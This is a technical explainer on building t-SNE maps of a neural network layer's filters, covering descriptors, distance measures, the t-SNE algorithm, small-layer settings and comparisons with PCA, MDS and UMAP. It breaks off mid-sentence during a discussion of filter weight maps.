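# Mapping the filters of a neural network layer with t-SNE

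## What does a map of a layer's filters show?

A filter map is a scatterplot of one layer of a neural network. Each point stands for one of the layer's filters, which are small pattern detectors with weights set by training, and filters that resemble each other should end up close together. Researchers draw such maps because a layer can hold hundreds or thousands of filters, too many to look at one by one. The usual tool is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It takes objects described by long lists of numbers and places them on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Whoever makes the map decides what counts as resemblance, so two people can draw quite different maps of the same layer without either making a mistake.

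Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, a design for recognising images. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), these networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and another design, the transformer, took over from 2021. The early filter maps therefore come from networks that are now old, but convolutional layers are still the easiest place to see what a filter is.

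### A layer in numbers

In the lecture's example, the input is a 32×32-pixel colour image with three channels, stored as a 3×32×32 block of numbers. A filter is a 3×5×5 block of 75 weights. The layer places the filter over one 5×5 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is a single number, which is high when the patch looks like the pattern in the weights. The filter then moves one pixel and the layer repeats the calculation. A window 5 pixels wide fits into 32 pixels at 28 positions (32 − 5 + 1), so one filter turns one image into a 28×28 grid of values, called its activation map.

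This layer has six filters, whose weights form a 6×3×5×5 weight tensor of 450 numbers. Each filter also has one bias. The layer produces six activation maps, a 6×28×28 output. Normally, a rectified linear function (ReLU) then replaces every negative value with zero. The next layer takes the six maps as input, much as the first layer took the three colour channels. A filter always spans the full depth of its input, so a 5×5 filter in the next layer needs 6×5×5 = 150 weights.

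Each of the six output channels is a unit. In a fully connected layer, the other common type, a unit has one weight for every input value (3,072 for this image) and produces a single number per image instead of a grid. Strictly speaking, a filter is the set of weights that a convolutional unit applies to its input, but people also call the unit itself a filter.

Researchers count units differently, which matters when comparing maps. In *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli*, Dong and Hu (2016) count one neuron for every position in every activation map, which gives 14×14×512 = 100,352 neurons in each of the last four convolutional layers of VGG, an image network from 2014. By the count above, each of those layers has 512 units, and so 512 points in a filter map, because all 196 positions in an activation map share the same weights. In *DeepEyes*, which presents a system for inspecting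 networks while they train, Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) argue for the smaller count because a filter detects its pattern wherever it occurs in the image, and so reveals more about what the layer has learned than any single position does.

### One table, two maps

Suppose someone runs a set of images through a layer and writes the results in a table, with one row per image and one column per unit. For a convolutional unit each cell needs a single number, and the largest value in the activation map will do. Here is an invented layer with four units:

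| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Lorry | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Each row of the table describes an image. The cat's row is (12, 4, 3, 0) and the dog's is (9, 3, 1, 3), and the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them is 4.8. The bus and the lorry are also 4.8 apart, while no animal is closer than 8.7 to a vehicle. A layout method given the four rows will draw a map of images with four points, the two animals on one side and the two vehicles on the other.

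Each column of the same table describes a unit. Unit 1's column is (12, 9, 0, 3), its responses to the four pictures. Giving the columns to a layout method produces a filter map, which also has four points, but each point represents a unit instead of a picture.

Neuroscientists have long kept records in this form. Dong and Hu describe a table with 806 pictures as rows and 674 neurons from two macaques as columns. The columns show how selective each neuron is, and the rows show how few neurons respond strongly to a given picture. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) define a neuron in an artificial network as the vector of its outputs over a dataset. They distinguish this from the more familiar vector of a whole layer's response to one input.

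Most t-SNE pictures of neural networks represent each input by the values it produces in a layer. In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy took 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet challenge, a standard test of image recognition, and recorded each one's code, the 4,096 values it produced in a fully connected layer near the end of a convolutional network. He then ran a fast version of t-SNE on the codes and placed each photograph at its point, so that photographs with similar codes appear near each other. Every point is a photograph, and the 4,096 units serve only as input coordinates, though the result is easily mistaken for a picture of what the layer contains. Karpathy also posted the raw codes, so anyone could make a filter map of the same layer from the same data by swapping the table's rows and columns and running t-SNE on 4,096 points with 50,000 values each.

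A flat map cannot exactly preserve distances in a 4,096-dimensional space, so photographs that are neighbours on the map can have full codes that are far apart. One version of his picture shows this by colouring the seams between neighbouring photographs bright red where their codes are far apart and black where they are close.

Maps that plot images rather than units are still in regular use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses t-SNE to map test images by their activations in the penultimate layer of each network it compares. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does the same for astronomical detections with UMAP, a more recent neighbour-based method, and colours each point by whether the classifier got it right.

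A filter map also depends more on the individual units than a map of images does. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes doesn't change the straight-line distances between images, so the map of images need not change. The columns do change, because each new axis is a mixture of the old units. A filter map therefore assumes that it makes sense to draw individual units, which a map of images doesn't have to assume. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues gave some reason to doubt this assumption. They found that in a network trained on small photographs, 25 well-chosen directions, each a mixture of units, gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a fully connected layer. Later researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find directions to study in place of units.

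### Where the maps came from, and what people look for in them

Maps of units appeared in 2016. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues drew the neurons of fully connected layers as points in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, which a journal accepted that July and published in January 2017. They believed they were the first to do so, and they used multidimensional scaling (MDS), a layout method that tries to preserve all pairwise distances. In August 2016, Chung, Suh and colleagues presented *ReVACNN* at a workshop. This tool ran t-SNE on the filters of a small convolutional network during training, but the network's layers had only 16 or 20 filters, so the maps had very few points. *DeepEyes*, by Pezzotti and colleagues, later also used t-SNE for convolutional filters, comparing them by their responses to sampled image patches. Pezzotti and colleagues name Rauber's map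 as the only earlier work in this direction, so they seem to have missed the workshop paper.

People mostly hope to find redundancy. If several filters sit in a tight clump, the layer may have learned the same thing several times and could perhaps be smaller. Chung and colleagues read clumps of similar weights this way, and suggested that a future version of their tool might recommend removing a filter from a clump. Pezzotti and colleagues likewise treat many filters with the same response pattern as a sign of an oversized layer. This is a reasonable guess, but the map shows only that the filters are alike by some measure, not how removing one would affect the network's output.

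A looser group can instead be read as a family of related detectors. Rauber and colleagues, for instance, found that neurons useful for recognising the same class tended to lie together after training. They positioned the neurons by their responses and used class information only afterwards, to colour the points. This matters because a map that used the classes to place its points would almost inevitably group them by class.

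A filter map is less dependable than it looks for finding unusual filters, such as one far from all others, a dead one that never responds, or one that responds to everything. A dead filter's column is all zeros. If the map uses straight-line distance, all dead filters should land in one spot because their columns are identical, and any live filters with weak responses should be close by. If it uses correlation, a dead filter has no defined distance to any other, because a column that never varies has no correlation with another column. DeepEyes has a separate display for finding such filters, which shows how strongly and how often each one responds, and that is probably the better place to look.

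### The three choices behind a filter map

Every filter map depends on a descriptor, a distance and a layout method. Changing any of them can move the points, but authors do not always state all three.

The descriptor is the list of numbers that represents each unit. ReVACNN offered four: the filter's weights, the gradients of those weights (how the training error would change if each weight changed slightly), the activation map for one chosen image, and the gradients of that activation map. In the six-filter layer above, the weights give 75 numbers per unit and the activation map gives 784. Weights describe what a unit computes from its immediate input, while an activation map describes its response to one image, and filters that respond alike to that image may respond differently to another. A descriptor built from many images depends less on any single image, although it still depends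 on which images were used.

Someone who uses many images must also decide how to handle position. Keeping only a unit's largest value for each image gives 1,000 numbers per unit for 1,000 images. When Raghu and colleagues compare two versions of the same convolutional layer, they keep the values at every position and join the grids end to end, which for a 28×28 map would make 784,000 numbers per unit. Two units that respond to the same pictures but in different corners count as different if every position is kept, but may count as identical if only the largest value is kept.

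The distance turns two descriptors into one number, and it can change the answer completely. Rauber and colleagues used 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between two units' responses. Pezzotti and colleagues used a weighted Jaccard similarity: at each input take the smaller of the two responses and add these up, then divide by the sum of the larger ones, so that identical units score 1. The invented table gives the following results:

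| Pair | Straight-line distance | 1 − \|r\| | Weighted Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | 10.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Units 2 and 3 | 3.7 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Units 1 and 4 | 19.0 | 0 | 0.14 |

Unit 1 responds three times as strongly as unit 2 to every picture. Correlation ignores scale, so by that measure they are identical. The other two measures are sensitive to scale and make unit 3 the nearest neighbour of unit 2, although the responses of units 2 and 3 are uncorrelated. Units 1 and 4 are perfectly negatively correlated, with one responding more to animals and the other to vehicles, yet 1 − |r| puts them at distance zero because it discards the sign. Rauber and colleagues intended this, since a neuron whose response drops for a class also carries information about that class. Neighbours on such a map can therefore respond in opposite ways rather than detect the same thing.

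The layout method is applied last and receives only the distances or the descriptors. Rauber and colleagues used t-SNE for their maps of images but MDS for their maps of neurons, because they thought overall distances mattered more between neurons and because MDS placed neurons that serve the same class more coherently in preliminary trials. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a 2025 review, gives the opposing argument: in high dimensions all distances tend to become similar, so a method that tries to preserve them all often produces nothing useful. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP avoid this by concentrating on near neighbours, but the wide gaps on the finished map become hard to interpret. The astronomers who mapped their detections with UMAP warn against reading much into distances across the whole plane, and the same caution applies to maps of filters.

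## How does t-SNE place filters on a plane?

t-SNE turns the distances between filters into probabilities. Close filters get a high probability of being neighbours, and distant filters get one near zero. The method then calculates a second set of probabilities from the positions of points on a plane, and moves the points until the two sets agree as well as they can. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, adapted this idea from stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002. They tested t-SNE on pictures of digits, faces and objects, on words and on Netflix data, but not on filters. Nothing in the formulas depends on what the points stand for, though, so they carry over unchanged.

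### From distances to probabilities

Write dᵢⱼ for the original distance between filters i and j. t-SNE centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on filter i, takes the curve's height at the distance of each other filter, and divides by the total:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every filter k except i. The bandwidth σᵢ sets the width of the bell curve. p(j|i) is the probability of picking filter j as a neighbour of i, if each other filter is picked in proportion to the height of the curve at that filter. A filter can't be its own neighbour, so p(i|i) is zero.

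For example, a layer might have four filters, with B, C and D at squared distances 1, 4 and 9 from A. With a bandwidth of 1, the three heights are exp(−0.5) = 0.607, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4.5) = 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. D is three times as far from A as B is but about 55 times less likely to be drawn, so a filter's influence on the calculation falls quickly with distance.

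How quickly depends on the bandwidth, which the user doesn't set directly. The user sets the perplexity, a measure of how many neighbours a filter effectively has:

Perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the probability is spread. For filter A it is 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.79, so the perplexity is 2^0.79, or about 1.7. The perplexity would be 3 if B, C and D were equally likely, and 1 if B had all the probability. A value of 1.7 means that A has between one and two effective neighbours.

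Perplexity rises with bandwidth, so a simple search can find the bandwidth that gives the value the user asked for. The program tries a bandwidth, calculates the perplexity, and goes up or down accordingly, halving the remaining range each time. For filter A the search would pass through values like these:

| Bandwidth | Probability of B | Probability of C | Probability of D | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
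| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 1.16 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.8 |

A perplexity of 2 therefore gives this filter a bandwidth of about 1.16. Every other filter gets its own bandwidth, narrow where filters are densely packed and wide where they are sparse. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical settings for the perplexity and describe the results as fairly robust within that range. The documentation for scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a popular Python implementation, recommends the same range but warns that different values can give significantly different results. For a small layer, it is safer to assume that the choice of perplexity matters.

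Separate bandwidths make the probabilities lopsided. Suppose D is an outlier, at squared distances 9, 13 and 16 from A, C and B. A is a long way off, but it is still the nearest filter D has. At a perplexity of 1.7, the probability of drawing A from D's position is 0.83, while the probability of drawing D from A's position is 0.01. t-SNE averages the two directions:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

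Here n is the number of filters, so the pair A–D gets (0.01 + 0.83) / 8, or about 0.11. Dividing by 2n makes the values for all ordered pairs add up to 1. (Readers who compare formulas will notice that openTSNE's *How t-SNE works*, the guide to another Python implementation, divides by 2 only, which makes the total n instead of 1.)

The averaging ensures that outliers influence the layout. With one shared bell curve for the whole layer, an outlier would have a tiny probability with every other filter, so its position on the map would hardly affect the cost. Averaging guarantees that the values for each filter add up to more than 1/2n. But t-SNE also ties an isolated filter to its nearest neighbours, no matter how far away they are, which is a drawback for someone looking for unusual filters.

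### Why the plane needs a different curve

The plane gets its own probabilities. Write mᵢⱼ for the distance between the points for i and j on the map:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + mᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + mₖₗ²)⁻¹

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different filters k and l. The curve 1/(1 + m²) is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". SNE used a Gaussian here too, and its maps tended to crowd the filters into the middle.

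A plane has too little room to preserve the distances between points in a high-dimensional space, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from each other, but on a plane only three can. Ten dimensions also have far more room at a moderate distance, because doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4. A filter may have many moderately similar filters around it, and they don't all fit at the right distance on a plane. If the close neighbours are placed correctly, the moderately distant ones have to go too far out. In SNE, each of these then exerts a slight pull inwards, and together these pulls close the gaps between groups.

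The Student t-distribution has a heavier tail than the Gaussian, so it falls off more slowly with distance. Leaving aside the normalising sums, SNE's Gaussian represents a similarity of 0.5 by a map distance of 0.83 and a similarity of 0.01 by a distance of 2.1. The t-distribution represents the same similarities by distances of 1 and 9.9. Close neighbours therefore stay roughly where they were, but weakly similar filters can sit nearly five times further apart without any mismatch. This removes the unwanted inward pulls, and groups move apart. The stretching is also one reason the width of a gap on the map is a poor guide to the original distance.

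When the map distance m is large, the curve is close to 1/m², so the ratio between two large distances matters much more than their absolute size. Two compact groups that are far apart therefore interact almost like two single points.

### What a misplaced pair costs

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

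The cost is zero if every qᵢⱼ equals its pᵢⱼ, and positive otherwise. It is higher when the map separates similar filters than when it places dissimilar ones close together. Suppose one pair of filters has a probability of 0.1 in the original data, but the map puts the two points so far apart that their probability there is 0.001. If all the other pairs keep their correct proportions, the cost is 0.37 (using natural logarithms). In the opposite case, where the pair has a probability of 0.001 in the original data and 0.1 in the map, the cost is 0.10, a little over a quarter as much.

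The reason is easier to see after expanding the logarithm:

C = constant + Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(1 + mᵢⱼ²) + log Z

Z is the sum in the denominator of the formula for qᵢⱼ. The middle term grows when two filters with a high pᵢⱼ move apart, which directly increases the cost function. For dissimilar filters, pᵢⱼ is close to zero, so the middle term barely depends on their positions, and moving them together mainly raises Z. Because the map's probabilities must add up to 1, any probability given to dissimilar filters is taken from similar ones across the whole map.

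Closeness on the map is only somewhat more reliable than separation, because t-SNE may still put dissimilar filters side by side if there is no better place for them on the plane.

### Moving the points

To reduce the cost, the program calculates its gradient, which gives the direction in which the cost rises fastest as each point moves. If yᵢ is the position of filter i on the plane, then

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + mᵢⱼ²)⁻¹

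Each pair of points behaves as though a spring connected them. If pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, the map shows the filters as less similar than they are, and the spring pulls the points together. If pᵢⱼ is smaller, the spring pushes them apart. openTSNE separates the attraction from the repulsion. The attraction comes from the term containing pᵢⱼ, so it acts mostly between original neighbours, while the repulsion acts between all points regardless of what they represent.

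At the start the points are practically on top of each other, so every ordered pair has the same probability on the map. With four filters there are 12 ordered pairs, and each gets 1/12, or 0.08. Adding a squared distance of 5 between B and C completes the example, and the first forces at a perplexity of 1.7 are as follows:

| Pair | Squared original distance | pᵢⱼ | qᵢⱼ at the start | First force |
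|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Attraction |
| A–C | 4 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Attraction |
| B–C | 5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Repulsion |
| A–D | 9 | 0.11 | 0.08 | Attraction |
| C–D | 13 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Repulsion |
| B–D | 16 | 0.01 | 0.08 | Repulsion |

t-SNE works with how near two filters are relative to their other neighbours. A is the nearest filter to both B and D, so A and D attract while B and C repel, although B and C are closer to each other than A and D are. The targets for A–C and A–D are almost equal for the same reason, although the original distances are 2 and 3.

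The program repeats this calculation many times, moving the points a little after each one:

Y(t) = Y(t−1) − η ∂C/∂Y + α(t) (Y(t−1) − Y(t−2))

Y(t) holds all the positions after step t. The learning rate η sets the step size, and the momentum α(t) carries over part of the previous movement. The 2008 paper prints a plus sign before η, but gradient descent requires a minus. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps, an adaptive learning rate that started at 100, and a momentum of 0.5 that rose to 0.8 after 250 steps.

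They also multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 steps, which they call early exaggeration. In the example, this raises the value for B–C to 0.22, so B and C attract instead of repelling each other, while C–D and B–D still repel. In a large layer, similar filters quickly contract into tight groups with a lot of empty space between them, and whole groups can then move past each other into a better arrangement. Today, scikit-learn multiplies by 12, and openTSNE typically keeps the exaggeration on for 250 steps. According to openTSNE's guide, skipping this phase can break a large group into pieces scattered over the map.

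The starting positions matter because the cost function has many local minima, layouts that no small movement can improve. Van der Maaten and Hinton started from a tiny random cloud, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction, and got a different map each time, though the quality varied little. Van der Maaten, in *t-SNE*, his page of advice for users, considers it fine to run the method ten times and keep the map with the lowest cost, as long as the data and the perplexity stay the same. scikit-learn now starts by default from a PCA layout (a linear projection) because this usually makes the large-scale arrangement more stable.

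### Using any measure of similarity

The formulas use the descriptors only through the distances dᵢⱼ, so t-SNE can work from a table of distances between every pair of filters, without the weights or activations. In scikit-learn, the setting `metric="precomputed"` lets the user supply such a table as input. t-SNE could therefore use distances such as 1 − |r|, which Rauber and colleagues used for their MDS maps of neurons, or 1 minus the weighted Jaccard similarity from DeepEyes.

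The table should contain plain distances, because scikit-learn has squared every distance itself since version 1.1. MathWorks describes the same squaring in its MATLAB version. This matters for correlation because 1 − r already behaves like a squared distance. If two filters' responses are rescaled to mean zero and length one, the squared straight-line distance between them is exactly 2(1 − r). Suppose a filter has a correlation of 0.9 with one filter and 0.5 with another. The values of 1 − r are 0.1 and 0.5, a ratio of 5, but squaring them raises the ratio to 25. The bandwidth search corrects for the overall scale of the distances but not for this distortion. Supplying √(1 − r) or √(1 − |r|) avoids it.

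scikit-learn also can't use its PCA start with a table of distances, because PCA needs the descriptors themselves. It accepts starting positions from the user, so one solution is to compute an MDS layout from the same table, shrink it so that the points begin close together, and start from that.

t-SNE can also run without the Gaussian step. Van der Maaten's advice page explains how to use similarities directly as the pᵢⱼ, by setting each filter's similarity to itself to zero, making the table symmetric and scaling it to add up to 1. This removes the bandwidth search and the choice of perplexity, so the similarity measure alone determines how local the map is. A measure that gives most pairs a moderate similarity will probably produce a map without clear structure, because the probabilities will be nearly equal.

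### What changes in a small layer

Most advice about t-SNE is for datasets with thousands of points or more. A convolutional layer may have only 64 filters, and running more images through the network doesn't add any.

A filter in a layer of 64 has 63 possible neighbours, so its perplexity cannot exceed 63. It reaches 63 only if all the neighbours are equally likely, and the probabilities then don't show which filters are similar. scikit-learn requires a perplexity below the number of points, so its default of 30 would fail on the layers of 16 and 20 filters that Chung and colleagues mapped in ReVACNN.

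A perplexity well below the maximum can still be too high for a small layer. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a perplexity of 40 throughout, which was under 1% of their 6,000 digits and 10% of their 400 faces, but would be more than 60% of a layer of 64 filters. Even the default of 30 is about half of such a layer, and a map that treats half the layer as each filter's neighbourhood can't show much fine grouping. Van der Maaten writes on his t-SNE page that an evenly filled ball of points usually means the perplexity is far too high. For 64 filters, a perplexity between 5 and 15 is probably a better starting point, and drawing maps at several values helps show which groups persist.

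A common shortcut also stops working in a layer of only 64 filters. Because distant points have almost no probability, openTSNE keeps only the nearest neighbours of each point, three times as many as the perplexity. At a perplexity of 21, that already includes all 63 other filters. At 30, it would require 90 neighbours, more than the layer has.

Speed is no longer a concern. The exact calculation compares every pair of filters at every step, which is 2,016 pairs for 64 filters and about 8.4 million for 4,096. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered exact t-SNE practical up to roughly 10,000 points. *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (Van der Maaten, 2014) introduced an approximation that can handle millions of points by treating each distant cluster as a single point. scikit-learn uses this approximation by default, but has an exact option for cases where errors in the neighbours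 must stay below 3%. Another approximation calculates the repulsion on a grid, and openTSNE's guide notes that it can be slower than the exact method when there are few points. In the guide's example, the grid has 225 points and the data only 60. For a layer of filters, there is little reason not to use the exact method and use the time saved for repeated runs.

Other defaults matter less. The scikit-learn documentation recommends reducing very long descriptors to about 50 numbers with PCA before running t-SNE, and van der Maaten and Hinton reduced theirs to 30. The descriptors of 64 filters can vary along at most 63 independent directions, so keeping 63 components loses nothing, even if each descriptor began with a million values. scikit-learn's automatic learning rate is 50 for any layer of up to 2,400 filters.

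### How PCA, MDS and UMAP differ

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions in descriptor space along which the filters vary most, and projects every filter onto them. It preserves as much of the variance as any flat projection can, and gives the amount preserved. But it can't unfold a curved arrangement, and two filters that differ only in a direction perpendicular to both get the same position.

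A common version of MDS minimises the sum of squared errors over all the distances in the table:

Stress = Σ (dᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ)²

Long distances dominate this sum. Drawing a distance of 10 as 8 adds 4 to the total, while the same 20% error on a distance of 1 adds only 0.04. An MDS map can therefore get the broad layout right but misplace the closest neighbours, which are the ones needed to find near-duplicate filters. A slightly different version, classical MDS, gives the same result as PCA projection when the distances are straight-line distances.

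Van der Maaten and Hinton compared t-SNE with Sammon mapping, a relative of MDS that gives short distances more weight. On 6,000 handwritten digits, Sammon mapping produced a ball in which only the 0s, 1s and 7s were somewhat separate, while t-SNE separated all ten digits almost perfectly. This is good evidence that t-SNE can find groups when they exist, but the filters of a layer may not form groups at all.

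UMAP is much closer to t-SNE. It also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, but it treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas t-SNE makes all pairs share a total probability of 1. Placing two non-neighbours close together therefore adds a separate penalty for that pair, at least in theory. In practice, UMAP applies attraction only between nearest neighbours and repulsion only to a random sample of points. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) reports earlier work showing that these shortcuts significantly change what UMAP optimises.

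| Method | What it tries to preserve | What it gives up | Same map every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Overall variance | Differences outside two directions | Yes, apart from mirroring |
| MDS | All pairwise distances, mainly the long ones | Accuracy among close neighbours | Yes for the classical version, not always for others |
| t-SNE | Which filters are near neighbours | Gap widths and group sizes | Only with a fixed start |
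| UMAP | Which filters are near neighbours | Gap widths and group sizes | Only with a fixed random seed |

According to openTSNE's guide, if the data really vary in many more than two directions, no method can preserve both the neighbourhoods and the overall arrangement on a plane. The guide gives this as a reason to doubt that UMAP will produce a more faithful overall layout than t-SNE, although people often choose it for that purpose.

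Draganov and Dohn also show that a UMAP map can be weak evidence of what the data look like. They took points on a flat sheet in three dimensions and added either a line of points sticking out of the sheet or heavy noise at right angles to it. The PCA map changed each time, but the UMAP map stayed much the same. Then they added 10 or 20 points exactly on the surface of a rolled-up sheet, without changing its shape. The PCA map stayed the same, but the UMAP maps were clearly different. If two layers differ by a handful of filters, some of the visible difference between their UMAP maps probably comes from the method.

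## What do maps built from filter weights show?

A map built from weights places filters close together when their weights form similar patterns. Making one requires only the saved network and no test images. But weights are an indirect guide to behaviour. Filters with very different weights can respond almost identically to real images, and even filters that share the same weights can respond to different things if they receive different inputs.

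Chung and colleagues ran t-SNE on weights in ReVACNN, but only for very small layers. The large studies of trained weights used methods other than t-SNE and UMAP, though they still indicate what structure a weight map could show.

### From a grid of weights to a descriptor

The descriptor is a list of the filter's weights, in the same order for every filter. For example, a 3×3 filter with 512 input channels becomes a list of 4,608 numbers. The descriptor leaves out the bias, which affects how easily the unit responds.

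The weights can be listed in any order, because shuffling the nine positions of every 3×3 filter in the same way changes none of the usual distances between filters. These distances therefore don't depend on which weights are next to each other in the grid, so they can't be used to detect the same shape in two different places.

Filters from separately trained networks usually can't share such a map. The order of channels in each network is arbitrary, so the seventh channel in one doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other. First layers are an exception if both networks take red, green and blue inputs in the same order.

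### How the choice of distance changes the neighbours

Take a 3×3 filter V with the row (−1, 0, 1) repeated three times. It subtracts the left column from the right, so it responds to vertical edges where the image gets brighter from left to right. Its horizontal counterpart H has the rows (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The descriptors are:

V = (−1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1)

H = (−1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)

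The squared straight-line distance between the two filters is 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 12. A third filter, 3V, is V with every weight tripled. It differs from V by 2V, whose squared weights add up to 24. By this measure, V is closer to a filter for a different kind of edge than to a stronger copy of itself.

Cosine distance avoids this by comparing only the directions of the two lists. It is 1 − cos, where cos is the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by the lengths of both lists. Absolute cosine distance is 1 − |cos|, which also ignores the sign:

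| Pair | Squared straight-line distance | Cosine distance | Absolute cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and H | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| V and 3V | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| V and −V | 24 | 2 | 0 |

Ignoring scale usually makes sense because a network can often compensate for it. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). If a unit's weights and bias are tripled and the next layer's weights on that unit's output are divided by three, the network's output stays the same for every image. Batch normalisation, a common step that divides each unit's outputs by their standard deviation, also cancels the tripling almost exactly. Ignoring scale makes less sense for a filter whose weights are all close to zero. Its small size may be the most important thing about it, but cosine distance compares only its direction, which may be mostly noise.

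Whether to ignore the sign is harder to decide. −V responds to edges that get darker from left to right. If a ReLU follows and the biases are zero, V and −V are never active at the same position, so cosine distance reasonably puts them as far apart as possible. If the next step is linear, it can undo the sign change by reversing the sign of its own weights, so the two filters are interchangeable and absolute cosine distance makes more sense. The right choice depends on what comes after the layer, which can't be determined from the layer's own weights.

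Researchers may also subtract each filter's mean weight before comparing filters. A filter with the row (0, 1, 2) repeated three times then becomes identical to V. But on a patch where every pixel is 1, V outputs 0 and the other filter outputs 9, so the subtraction removes a real difference in behaviour.

The simplest way to use cosine distance with t-SNE is to scale every descriptor to length 1 and keep the default straight-line distance, which then ranks the pairs in the same order as cosine distance.

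### Why filters with distant weights can behave alike

Suppose one 3×3 filter has the row (1, 0, 0) three times and another has (0, 0, 1) three times. The first adds up the left column of pixels in each patch, and the second adds up the right column. Their activation maps are the same apart from a shift of two pixels and some differences at the image border. But their cosine distance is 1, the same as for V and H. Subtracting each filter's mean first increases the distance to 1.5, which is larger than the distance of 1 between uncorrelated filters.

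Rotation changes the distance more gradually. An edge filter turned by an angle θ from V is approximately cos θ × V + sin θ × H, and its cosine similarity to V is cos θ. The cosine distance is therefore 0.13 after a turn of 30 degrees and 1 after 90 degrees. If a layer had edge filters at every angle, they would form a ring in descriptor space, which t-SNE can break into an open curve. With absolute cosine distance, V and −V coincide, so half a turn completes the ring.

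Correlated input channels cause a similar problem. Suppose filter A applies V only to the red channel, and filter B applies V only to the green channel. Their descriptors share no nonzero positions, so the cosine distance between them is 1. On a black-and-white photograph, the red and green channels are equal, so both filters respond identically. The two channels are also closely related in most colour photographs, so the responses stay similar.

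This can be written as a formula. If w and u are the weights of two filters and x is an input patch written as a list, the average squared difference between their responses, before any bias or ReLU, is

average of (w·x − u·x)² = (w − u)ᵀ S (w − u)

S is a table of the average product of every pair of input values. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, the formula reduces to the ordinary squared distance between the weights, times a constant. But neighbouring pixels and related channels are correlated, so some differences in weights matter a lot and others hardly at all. Anyone who knows S can correct for this, but measuring S requires running images through the network, and the main advantage of a weight map is that it doesn't require this.

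### First layers and depthwise layers

Weight maps suit the first layer because its inputs are pixels, so each filter can be displayed as a small colour picture and a viewer can check whether neighbours on the map look alike. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2024) recounts that early work on convolutional networks found edge and colour detectors in first layers, but that the weights of deeper layers proved much harder to interpret.

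Depthwise layers are the other good case. An ordinary filter has a separate grid of weights, or slice, for every input channel, and adds up the results. A layer with 512 input channels and 512 output channels therefore has 262,144 slices. A depthwise layer has one slice per input channel, 512 in total, and keeps the results separate. A pointwise layer then mixes the channels at each position. Each depthwise filter is a single grid of 9, 25 or 49 weights, so a viewer can read it as a picture however deep the layer is in the network.

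The pointwise layer can also absorb a depthwise filter's scale factor, as Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. That factor can be negative, which supports using absolute cosine distance, which ignores sign. Moving the factor into the pointwise layer leaves the output unchanged only if no step between the two layers depends on several channels at once.

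Ordinary filters in deep layers are much less suitable. With 4,608 weights, two random filters typically have a cosine similarity about 0.015 above or below zero, so almost all pairs have a cosine distance between 0.97 and 1.03. t-SNE's bandwidth search will still find neighbours for every filter, even if they are barely closer than the rest. Trained filters aren't random, and near-duplicates would still stand out, but groups of less similar filters may not.

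*Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) describes a regularity that makes this worse. Its analysis of VGG-19, ResNet-50 and other networks found that the slices of an ordinary filter often follow one "blueprint", a shared pattern that the filter applies to its channels with different strengths. If two filters follow blueprints p and q with channel strengths a and b, the cosine between their full descriptors is

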